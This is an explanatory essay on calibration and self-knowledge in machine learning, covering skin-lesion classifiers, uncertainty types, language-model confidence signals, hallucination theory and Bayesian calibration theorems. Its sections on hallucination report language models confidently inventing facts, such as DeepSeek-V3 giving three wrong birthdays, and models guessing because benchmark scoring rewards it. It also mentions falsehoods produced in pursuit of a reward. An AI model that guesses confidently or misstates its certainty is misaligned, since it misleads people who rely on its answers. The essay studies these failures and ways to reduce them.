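# What an AI system cannot see about its own limits: calibration, blind spots and self-knowledge

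## What limits a learned system's view

Machine learning builds computer systems from examples. To make a system that tells cats from dogs, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until the model's outputs fit a large set of labelled pictures, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. What the system can do depends on the information that reached it. Its training examples cover only some situations. Its sensors, or the encoding that turns text and measurements into numbers, pass on only some properties of the world, and the features it has learned respond to only some of those. Can anyone describe these limits, find them by testing and tell users about them? How much of that work can the system do itself?

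An example makes the limits easier to tell apart. Suppose a skin clinic builds a classifier from 10,000 photographs of its own patients, which its staff took with an ordinary colour camera. The clinic's doctors labelled each photograph "mole" or "melanoma" (a dangerous skin cancer). For each new photograph, the classifier outputs two probabilities that add up to 100%, such as 85% mole and 15% melanoma. The clinic takes the label with the higher probability as the answer and that probability as the confidence.

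### Where the limits come from

All the classifier's training photographs show one clinic's patients under that clinic's lamps. Statisticians call the source of a model's examples its training distribution, and they call it distribution shift when the data in use differ from that source. Photographs that patients take at home, or photographs of patients from another country, would be a shift for this classifier. Such shifts can make real skin classifiers much less accurate. In *NeuroPlast*, a paper on a component of neural networks for medical images, researchers trained a model on images from Vienna and ran it unchanged on images from Barcelona. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%. Sensitivity to melanoma, the share of melanomas that the model caught, fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. The model was already weak on the Vienna images, so the result is better evidence that shift hurts performance than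 of how much a good system would lose.

The camera also limits what a system can learn. Dermatologists prefer a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with polarised light, which reduces reflection from the skin's surface and shows deeper layers. According to *BCN20000*, the paper describing the Barcelona image collection, earlier research found that this improves dermatologists' accuracy. If two lesions differ only in those deeper structures, the clinic's camera produces the same photograph of both, and more photographs of that kind would not help a system tell them apart.

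The classifier may not use the information it needs even when the photograph contains it. During training, a neural network forms internal features, called its learned representation, and whatever those features discard has no effect on the answer. If the clinic's staff had tended to lay a ruler beside suspicious lesions, a feature that responds to rulers would have helped in training but would be useless elsewhere. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) reproduce a real case from text classification. A model correctly rated a scathing film review as negative, but rated it positive after someone changed the word "this" to "that" and left all the criticism intact.

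A system's view is also limited by its hypothesis class, the set of answers or world-models it can represent. The clinic's classifier can answer only "mole", "melanoma" or some mixture of the two, even for a patient with basal cell carcinoma, a different skin cancer. More training on those two labels won't change that. Statisticians call it misspecification when the truth lies outside the hypothesis class. Large neural networks can approximate almost any function of their input, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that this kind of limit nearly vanishes for them, provided that other assumptions hold, including that the list of possible outcomes stays fixed.

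A public competition in 2019 tested classifiers of eight skin diagnoses on a set of images that included categories absent from the training data. Images from those categories made up 2,047 of the 8,238 test images, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. Combalia, Rotemberg and colleagues (2022) analysed the entries in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. They found that the 25 best algorithms wrongly labelled 47.1% of the images from the untrained categories as malignant, and they point out that such errors would lead to many needless biopsies in a clinic.

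### Kinds of ignorance

A classifier given a blurred photograph might output 52% mole and 48% melanoma. The near-even split shows that the classifier can't reliably tell which it is, so a nurse can send the patient to a doctor.

If the classifier labels a melanoma as a mole with 97% confidence, it has made a confident error. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two everyday photographs that an image classifier mislabeled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other as "stone wall" with 88%. Such errors may cluster. For example, the clinic's classifier might miss nearly all melanomas on the soles of the feet while reporting high confidence. It would then have a blind spot, a region of inputs where a system errs and its confidence gives no warning.

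The patient with basal cell carcinoma is a case of unawareness, because the system's possible diagnoses don't include the right one. Even a hesitant output misleads here, since a split of 55% to 45% divides all the probability between two wrong diagnoses. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a simpler example. Someone who estimates the bias of a coin from a long run of tosses can put a sound margin of error on the estimate. If a new rule then allows a toss to count as "invalid", the margin doesn't account for that outcome, because it was calculated for heads and tails only.

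Statisticians sort uncertainty by whether anything could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to randomness in the outcome, as with the toss of a fair coin, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is due to a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may think the two equally likely, as with the coin, but a dictionary would settle it.

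A single probability cannot show which of the two kinds of uncertainty is present. A common remedy is to train several models and compare them. Suppose ten versions of the skin classifier all output 50% melanoma for one photograph, while for another photograph five output 90% and five output 10%. Both photographs have an average of 50% and a total variance of 0.25. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) sets out a standard rule that counts the average of the models' own variances as aleatoric and the variance of their mean predictions as epistemic. The first photograph has an aleatoric variance of 0.25 and an epistemic variance of 0. The second has 0.09 and 0.16, a sign that the data do not establish which model is right.

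The division between irreducible (aleatoric) and reducible (epistemic) uncertainty depends on the set-up. When two diagnoses overlap in colour photographs, the uncertainty between them seems irreducible to anyone with only a camera, but a dermatoscope might separate them completely. *JUCAL* (2026) generalises the point: measuring an additional feature can shrink uncertainty that more examples of the old kind would not. Haußmann and colleagues see an exception in quantum physics, where on the standard theory radioactive decay is inherently random and no richer model would remove that randomness. Some critics would drop the division altogether; *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in it and proposes a replacement.

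A more practical problem is that both estimates come from the models themselves. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, generated data from a curve they had chosen and trained a group of networks to recover it. On one stretch, the curve was hard to learn and the data had almost no noise. The networks got the curve wrong there because of regularisation, a constraint on training that keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in the data. They still agreed closely with one another, so the epistemic estimate stayed low, and the error appeared in the aleatoric estimate as noise that did not exist. One artificial curve cannot show how common this is, but the cause is general. An error that all the models share does not make them disagree, and none of them has the true curve for comparison.

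### Measuring confidence

A system is calibrated at 90% confidence if about 90 of every 100 answers it gives at that confidence are right. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points.

Researchers often summarize calibration across all levels of confidence with a single number, the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. For example, a system's 100 most confident answers might have a gap of 0.20, while another 300 answers at 60% confidence have a gap of 0.04 because 168 of them, or 56%, are right. The error is then 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.08. This is much smaller than the gap of 0.20 in the most confident answers, which a user is most likely to act on without checking. Haußmann and colleagues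 warn that the measure can mask failures and that it depends on the choice of bins.

The Brier score squares the difference between each answer's stated probability and its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), then averages the squares over all answers. Lower is better. For the 100 answers at 90% confidence, each of the 70 right ones contributes 0.01 and each of the 30 wrong ones 0.81. The average is 0.25, the same score as stating 50% for every answer.

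Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't show which days are more likely to be wet. It only repeats the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, and so lacks discrimination. For a system that answers questions, discrimination is how well confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. One measure of it, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Pure guesswork gives an AUROC of 0.5. The table compares three ways of stating confidence in the same 100 answers, 70 of them right.

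| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every answer (the base rate) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 96% on 50 answers (48 right), 44% on the other 50 (22 right) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

Anyone with a set of answers marked right or wrong can move a system from the top row to the middle row by lowering its stated confidence. Moving it to the bottom row takes information about which answers are doubtful. The same information makes abstention possible, which means declining to answer or handing a case to someone else. A clinic that referred the 50 low-confidence cases in the bottom row to someone else would catch 28 of the 30 errors.

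These figures all describe the data they were computed on. A classifier that is calibrated for one clinic's patients may be badly miscalibrated for patients in another city. Haußmann and colleagues note that most methods for estimating uncertainty are calibrated only for data from the training source.

### Humility, and the work it asks for

Philosophers use the term intellectual humility for relating well to one's own limits. *Intellectual Humility* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2015) defines it as "proper attentiveness to, and owning of, one's intellectual limitations". Attentiveness means that a limitation comes to mind when it is relevant. Arrogant people rarely think of their limitations, while servile people think of little else. Owning a limitation means believing that one has it and that its bad results are due to it, admitting it, caring about it, and regretting it without hostility.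 The definition doesn't require a low opinion of oneself, and Whitcomb and colleagues argue that someone who rates their own strengths accurately can still be a model of humility.

Caring and regret presuppose a mind, and whether a classifier has one does not matter for clinical use. Epistemic humility in a machine is the part of the definition that an observer can check. The system's confidence drops where its reliability drops, its output shows this, and it acts accordingly, for instance by abstaining. A classifier that refers every patient to a doctor is the machine counterpart of a servile person.

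The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses a doctor who has just settled on a diagnosis when a colleague points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. Nothing about the patient has changed, but she now has reason to lower her confidence and check again. One approach the entry describes is to treat oneself as a measuring instrument and match one's confidence to one's expected reliability, which is calibration. The doctor could do this only because her colleague told her something about herself that was not in the case notes.

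Dealing with a machine's limits involves three tasks, which people often confuse. Describing the limits means recording what went into the system, such as data from one clinic, a colour camera and two labels. Auditing means testing for failures. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* did this by running a skin classifier on images from a hospital system new to it, about a quarter of them photographs taken by patients. Communicating means getting the result to the person who has to act on it, in time and in a usable form. A team can do one of these tasks without the others. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* states that its system covers eight diagnoses, and for that reason its test on the 2019 competition images omits the unknown categories. Readers therefore learn that the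 limit exists, but not what the system does with a case outside those eight diagnoses. Baehr (2022), one of Whitcomb's co-authors, has since argued that owning one's limitations is a matter of how one deals with other people, which would make communication part of humility.

There are four main arguments about how far an AI system can detect its own limits. The first is that models already produce usable signals of their own ignorance in the probabilities they assign, the agreement among their repeated answers or their internal activations. The second is that no reasoner can fully test its own framework, because it has to use that framework to run the test and is itself part of the world it is trying to model (a situation known as embedded agency). The third is that a model cannot flag what its training left out, because even out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs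 from an unfamiliar source, relies on features learned in the same training. The fourth is that people have to find the limits from outside, using fresh data, other instruments and testers who do not share the system's assumptions.

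## The case that models carry a usable signal of their own ignorance

Most of the evidence for this view comes from large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model reads a text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. A program picks one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get a different answer on each run. Proponents think that these probabilities, and the spread of answers they produce, show fairly well where a model is likely to be wrong. They would say that when a chatbot invents a date of birth, something inside the model usually already marks the date as a guess, and they would blame training for never teaching the chatbot to act on that signal.

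### Asking a model to grade itself

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). The team at Anthropic, an AI company, studied its own models in four sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They began with multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters closely matched how often those answers were right, and calibration almost always improved with size. Calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the 52-billion-parameter model chose too rarely. This is a bad sign for a model's ability to recognize its own unawareness, because "none of the above" is the right choice whenever the list omits the true answer.

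To extend the method to questions without a list of options, the researchers had a model grade its own answers. The model first answered a question freely. The researchers then put the question and answer into a new prompt, asked whether the proposed answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and recorded the probability the model gave to "(A)", which they call P(True). This probability was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50% when the prompt contained no solved examples, but twenty examples made it reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own answers to a question before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for long answers such as computer programs. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size.

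P(IK), the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate, made before it answers a question, of the chance that its answer will be right. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the network to produce this estimate. To train it, they drew 30 answers from the model for each of many trivia questions and counted the right ones. If 20 were right, the training data contained that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the best prediction was about 67%.

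After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.86. Its AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing short programs, 0.62 on school maths problems and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage, where it gave low scores to nearly everything. More varied training helped even on a task it did not include. When the researchers trained on all of these tasks except school maths, the AUROC on school maths rose to 0.75.

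P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. When the largest model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. This rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, even though they had trained P(IK) only on questions without added context.

Nearly all these results concern models that have had only next-word training. Developers train chatbots further, using people's judgements of their answers. Kadavath and colleagues tested one such model and found its calibration very poor. A single adjustment, which flattened all its probabilities by the same rule, largely corrected this on three different tests. The adjustment adds no information about individual questions, which suggests that the further training had distorted the signal without destroying it.

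### Ten answers, grouped by meaning

Another way to detect the signal is to ask the model the same question several times. If it has a firm basis for its answer, the answers should agree. But "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so counting different strings would make the model look unsure when it isn't. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this problem by measuring disagreement between meanings.

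Their method starts by drawing ten answers to a question. A language model, or a smaller program built for the purpose, then checks the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. Finally, the researchers compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. One of their examples is the question of what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes names a different mutant, G12D. Suppose that six of ten answers name G12C, three name G12D and one names something else. Taking each group's share of the answers as its probability, the semantic entropy is

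−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. The standard version of the method also uses the probabilities the model gave to its answers. A version that only counts answers performed about as well, and it works for models whose makers do not reveal those probabilities.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering trivia, biology, maths and real search queries. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The classifier did worse on types of question that were absent from its training data. Semantic entropy needs no training examples of right and wrong answers, so its accuracy doesn't depend on new questions resembling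 such examples. But it does raise false alarms. When some answers gave only the year a television service started and others gave the exact date, the method put them in different groups and marked a correct answer as uncertain.

The method's more serious gap is that it misses errors a model makes consistently. It is designed to catch what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that change with irrelevant details of the run. They state that it does not help when a model has learned a common misconception, produces falsehoods in pursuit of a reward, or reasons in a systematically flawed way. A model that repeats the same misconception ten times has a semantic entropy of 0, the same as when it repeats a well-known fact. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

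How much this matters depends on how many errors are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues think confabulations are a principal category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed the trained classifier even though the classifier can detect other errors too. This evidence is indirect and comes from 2023 models such as LLaMA 2 and Falcon. Some clinicians' guidance goes beyond this evidence. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 paper, calls the method readily usable as a safety gate in clinical work. Such a gate would stop many arbitrary answers, but it would let through an outdated dosage that the model gives every time.

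### Why a model guesses anyway

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods from a language model hallucinations. Semantic entropy would have flagged the question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation for why the model answered anyway, based on how models learn from text and how people test them.

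The part about learning concerns pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues generously assume that this text contains no errors, then compare generating a statement with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid.

Take all plausible statements of some kind, such as claims about birthdays, and suppose that V of them are valid and E are errors. Any language model can serve as a judge of these statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model generates it with a probability above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. To test the judge, draw half the test statements from the training source and half evenly from the errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

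rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (judge's rate of misclassification) − V/E − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the share of the training source that they make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

The bound comes from adding the errors that the judge accepts to those that it rejects. The model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/E, so if the judge accepts a tenth of all errors, the model generates them at least a tenth of the time. Suppose the judge also rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training source. Since the model imitates that source, about a tenth of its output must also be rejected statements. Little of this output can be valid, because there are only V valid statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must be errors. The two shares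 add up to about a fifth, which is twice the judge's misclassification rate because errors and valid statements each make up half of its test.

A model makes few errors where valid statements follow a pattern it can learn, as in spelling. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model whose training text never mentioned a person's birthday can't distinguish it from the 364 wrong dates.

A statistical result that Alan Turing found and I. J. Good published in 1953 shows how common such gaps are by estimating the chance that the next item from a source will be one that has not appeared before. If we remove one item from a sample and treat it as the next to arrive, it is new to the rest of the sample exactly when it occurred only once. The share of items that occur once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

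Suppose a training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of the birthday statements in further text from the same source would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the training text. A model that imitates the source has to produce such statements about as often, and it has to invent the dates. After corrections for lucky guesses and sample size, the theorem in Kalai and colleagues gives an error rate of at least 18%, provided δ is close to zero. With only 1,000 statements, however, the correction for sample size exceeds 100%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any errors.

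This does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that answers from a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but its δ is large because it doesn't imitate ordinary text. They call a small δ a weak form of calibration, but this kind of calibration concerns how often a model generates certain texts, not whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A chatbot that declines to give birthdays it doesn't know is poorly calibrated in this sense, though any confidence it states may match its accuracy perfectly.

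The theory deals with missing facts much better than with false ones. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up on the mathematics, points out that an earlier version of the framework defines truth only by the training source, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces statements that Wikipedia does not contain. Kadavath and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their own experiments do not separate the truth from what people say. A popular myth appears thousands of times in ordinary text, so a model can learn it as firmly as a fact.

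### How tests reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further and compare versions by their scores on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, but its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

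Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has a probability c of being right, the expected score for giving it is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints this as 2, a slip.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. The table gives the expected score for answering under four thresholds.

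| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The top row is the usual test, on which even a model that is 1% sure should answer. To score well under the other rows, a model needs a good estimate of its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioural calibration" for a model answering when its confidence is above the stated threshold and abstaining when it is below, whatever the threshold is. An examiner can check this by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

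Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it then judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about the headline score would have dropped it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers.

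In the same experiment, the models made little use of this signal on their own. They abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. The safeguard's success is good evidence that disagreement between answers carries information the models weren't using. It doesn't prove that better tests would be enough to make them use it, since the researchers changed only the instructions and the marking, without retraining the models.

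### Training for honest confidence

If training rewards lead models to guess, a different reward might train them to state their confidence honestly. Many recent models learn to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model give a confidence q with its answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward: (q − 1)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one.

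If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any answer, the model does best by stating q = p, which leaves p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. An answer with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09 on average.

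Some penalties that favour honest confidence lack this second property. With the logarithmic score, a common alternative, the penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest "50%" then gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A model could do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which gets a reward of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded penalties, such as the Brier score, can avoid this problem.

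The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create real uncertainty. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model trained with the usual reward. The next table compares how well different sources of confidence did on questions of the same type and, on average, on six other question sets.

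| Source of confidence | Calibration error, same type | AUROC, same type | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward, probability of the answer's words | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Usual reward, second model trained to judge answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Brier reward, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

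The top two rows, which describe the same model, strongly support this view. The model's stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the probabilities it assigned to its words still separated them fairly well. Training with the Brier reward brought similar information into the stated confidence and made it well calibrated.

Much of the improvement came from a change in the overall level of confidence, though. On questions of the same type, the Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21. The ordinary model would have scored 0.23 if it had stated 63% confidence in every answer, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On the other question sets, the new model's confidence was still off by 21 points on average, about half the error of the model before any reinforcement learning.

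Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to judge in advance whether they could answer a question. They put each trivia question to a model in one session and asked in a separate session whether it knew the answer. They made many slightly altered copies of the model and moved its parameters towards the copies that did best. Each copy got one point for answering the question correctly and one for correctly saying "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knew the answer. If only the "yes" or "no" had counted, a model could have got full marks by answering every question wrongly and always saying "no".

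Park and colleagues measured the result with d′, a statistic from psychology that is 0 when the "yes" answers carry no information and about 1 when they separate known from unknown questions moderately well. They report that it rose from 0.29 to 1.02 in a model with 3 billion parameters. Before training, the model claimed to know the answers to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, these figures were 71% and 31%. GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.68 without such training. Gemini's "yes" and "no" answers matched its performance on 91% of the questions. It said "yes" to 96% of the questions and got 93% right, so saying "yes" every time would have matched its performance slightly more often.

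Both methods correct a model that has already learned from data. In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) instead train the network on random noise before it sees any real examples. They trace part of the overconfidence of neural networks to the random parameters with which training normally begins, which can make even an untrained network strongly favour one answer. Nothing in noise makes one answer better than another, so the network learns to spread its confidence evenly.

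The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026 as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, according to KAIST's *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*. Asia Business Daily's *When AI Should Say 'I Don't Know'* reports that ordinary networks tended to give wrong answers with high confidence on data they had not learned, while networks given the warm-up training had lower confidence on such data. If this holds widely, networks could default to low confidence wherever training has not given them grounds for more. KAIST lists generative AI among the fields where it expects the method to be useful, so an effect on large language models is still only an expectation.

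### How much the view claims

These researchers claim that missing or thin knowledge usually leaves a measurable trace in a model, and that developers can calibrate this trace and train models to act on it. They don't claim that a model can flag all its mistakes. The experiments support their claims for the kinds of factual questions and school-level problems they tested. It is much less certain whether the trace remains reliable on unfamiliar questions, as P(IK)'s drop in performance from trivia to other tasks suggests, and even a reliable warning helps only if users act on it.

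It is also unclear how much of this signal is about the model itself. A model's P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, could be high because the question is easy for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of equal size, trained on different texts, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. One model's P(IK) averaged 46% and the other's 48% on the questions that only it got right, and both averaged 41% on the questions that only the other got right. So a small part of the signal was specific to each model, and the rest may have been a good estimate of how hard the questions were. Either kind of information would be enough for a user who only wants to know when to check an answer.

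## The case that no reasoner can fully test its own framework from inside

A language model's answer probabilities come from the same parameters as its answers, so one fault in those parameters can distort both. Some researchers think that every reasoner, human or machine, faces a version of this problem. Any check relies on assumptions about what could have happened and what would count as an error, and a reasoner who checks their own work takes those assumptions from the framework being checked. Extra care doesn't correct faulty assumptions. An accountant who adds up a ledger ten times will catch mistakes in the addition, but not an invoice that nobody entered.

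Statisticians, philosophers and economists developed most of this argument without AI in mind. Much of it consists of theorems, which makes it easier to see what each result assumes and where it applies.

### A forecaster who cannot expect to be miscalibrated

Several of these theorems concern Bayesian reasoners. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible course of events. When evidence rules out some of these courses, the Bayesian drops them and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to 100%. Such a reasoner is coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the laws of probability. Someone who breaks those laws can end up accepting a set of bets that is bound to lose money.

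The statistician A. P. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, asked what a coherent reasoner must think about their own calibration. His main example is a weather forecaster who states the chance of rain for the next day, knowing how all the earlier forecasts turned out. An examiner picks some of the days for a test, by any rule that uses only information available the day before. Let r be the share of test days with rain so far and f the average forecast for those days. Dawid proved that the forecaster's own prior gives a probability of one to

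r − f → 0,

provided that the examiner never stops adding test days. If the examiner picks the days with a forecast close to 30%, for instance, the forecaster must be certain that it will rain on about 30% of them in the long run.

The proof treats forecasting as a fair game. Each day's error is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the forecast. The forecast is what the forecaster expects given everything known so far, so the forecaster expects the next error to be zero on average, whatever the earlier errors were. Dawid divides the error on the nth test day by n. The sum of these scaled errors has a variance of at most ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41, however long the test runs. The sum therefore converges to a finite value with probability one, and by a standard lemma the ordinary average of the errors then converges to zero.

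The theorem holds whatever the forecaster's actual record is. Suppose the forecaster also states a median for the next day's highest temperature in Denver, a value the temperature is equally likely to be above or below. Dawid imagines that, over many days, 80% of the temperatures exceed their medians. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of this happening on at least 80 days out of 100 is less than one in a billion. An observer would conclude that the medians are too low. But the forecaster has already taken the whole record into account in choosing tomorrow's median, and by definition gives the temperature a 50% chance of exceeding it.

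A good prior would have raised the medians long before this point. But if they are still too low after all the learning that the prior allows, the forecaster cannot coherently correct them, because deciding that "my 50% really means 80%" would give one event two probabilities on the same evidence.

A simpler case shows how a forecaster can stay wrong no matter how much evidence comes in. Suppose the forecaster is sure a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and thinks the two equally likely, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two-thirds and each tail halves them. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. With 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, the odds are 2^100 to 1 in favour of two-thirds, so the forecaster gives the next toss a 67% chance of heads. Only half of the tosses with that forecast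 land heads. The forecaster still remains certain that forecasts and frequencies will agree in the end, because the prior gives a fair coin zero probability, which no evidence can raise.

Dawid found this hard to accept. He thought that a reasonable person should never give zero probability to something that could well happen, and miscalibration happens often. He advised treating one's own probabilities as tentatively as those of an outside statistical system, and changing them when the record discredits them. He admitted that such a change is incoherent and is not guaranteed to improve later forecasts.

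The statistician Joseph Kadane defended the Bayesian in a comment published with Dawid's paper. A complete prior specifies a response to every possible record, including every future discovery in meteorology, so Kadane asked why a bad record should prompt any further change. He also said that nobody could write such a prior down. His argument defends an ideal forecaster, but a real one has good reason to suspect that the prior left something out.

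### Can any method be calibrated on every sequence?

Dawid thought the conflict would disappear if some prior were calibrated whatever happened, which he considered doubtful but not impossible. Oakes (1985) ruled this out in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. After any history, a prior gives a definite forecast for the next day. Suppose that it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Then, among days with the same forecast, the frequency of rain always differs from the forecast by at least 50 percentage points. This is the short version of the argument that Foster and Hart (2022) give in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. In Oakes's version, the forecast determines the chance of rain, which never equals the forecast.

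Unlike the weather, people respond to forecasts. If drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam, the jam may never form.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, found that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing forecasts partly at random. They describe a game against Nature, an imagined opponent who picks the weather. Nature may know the forecaster's method and the whole record, but not the result of today's random draw. The forecaster can then match forecasts to frequencies as closely as desired, whatever Nature does.

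Foster and Hart explain such methods as a hedge against past errors. Suppose a forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. It has rained on 18 of the 30 days with a forecast of 50%, 3 more than the forecasts implied, and on 15 of the 30 days with a forecast of 60%, 3 fewer than implied. The forecaster now tosses a coin to choose between 50% and 60% for tomorrow. If it rains, either the surplus at 50% grows by 0.5 or the shortfall at 60% shrinks by 0.4. If it stays dry, either the surplus shrinks by 0.5 or the shortfall grows by 0.6. In both cases, the expected increase in error nearly equals the expected decrease, and steps finer than 10% make the two even closer.

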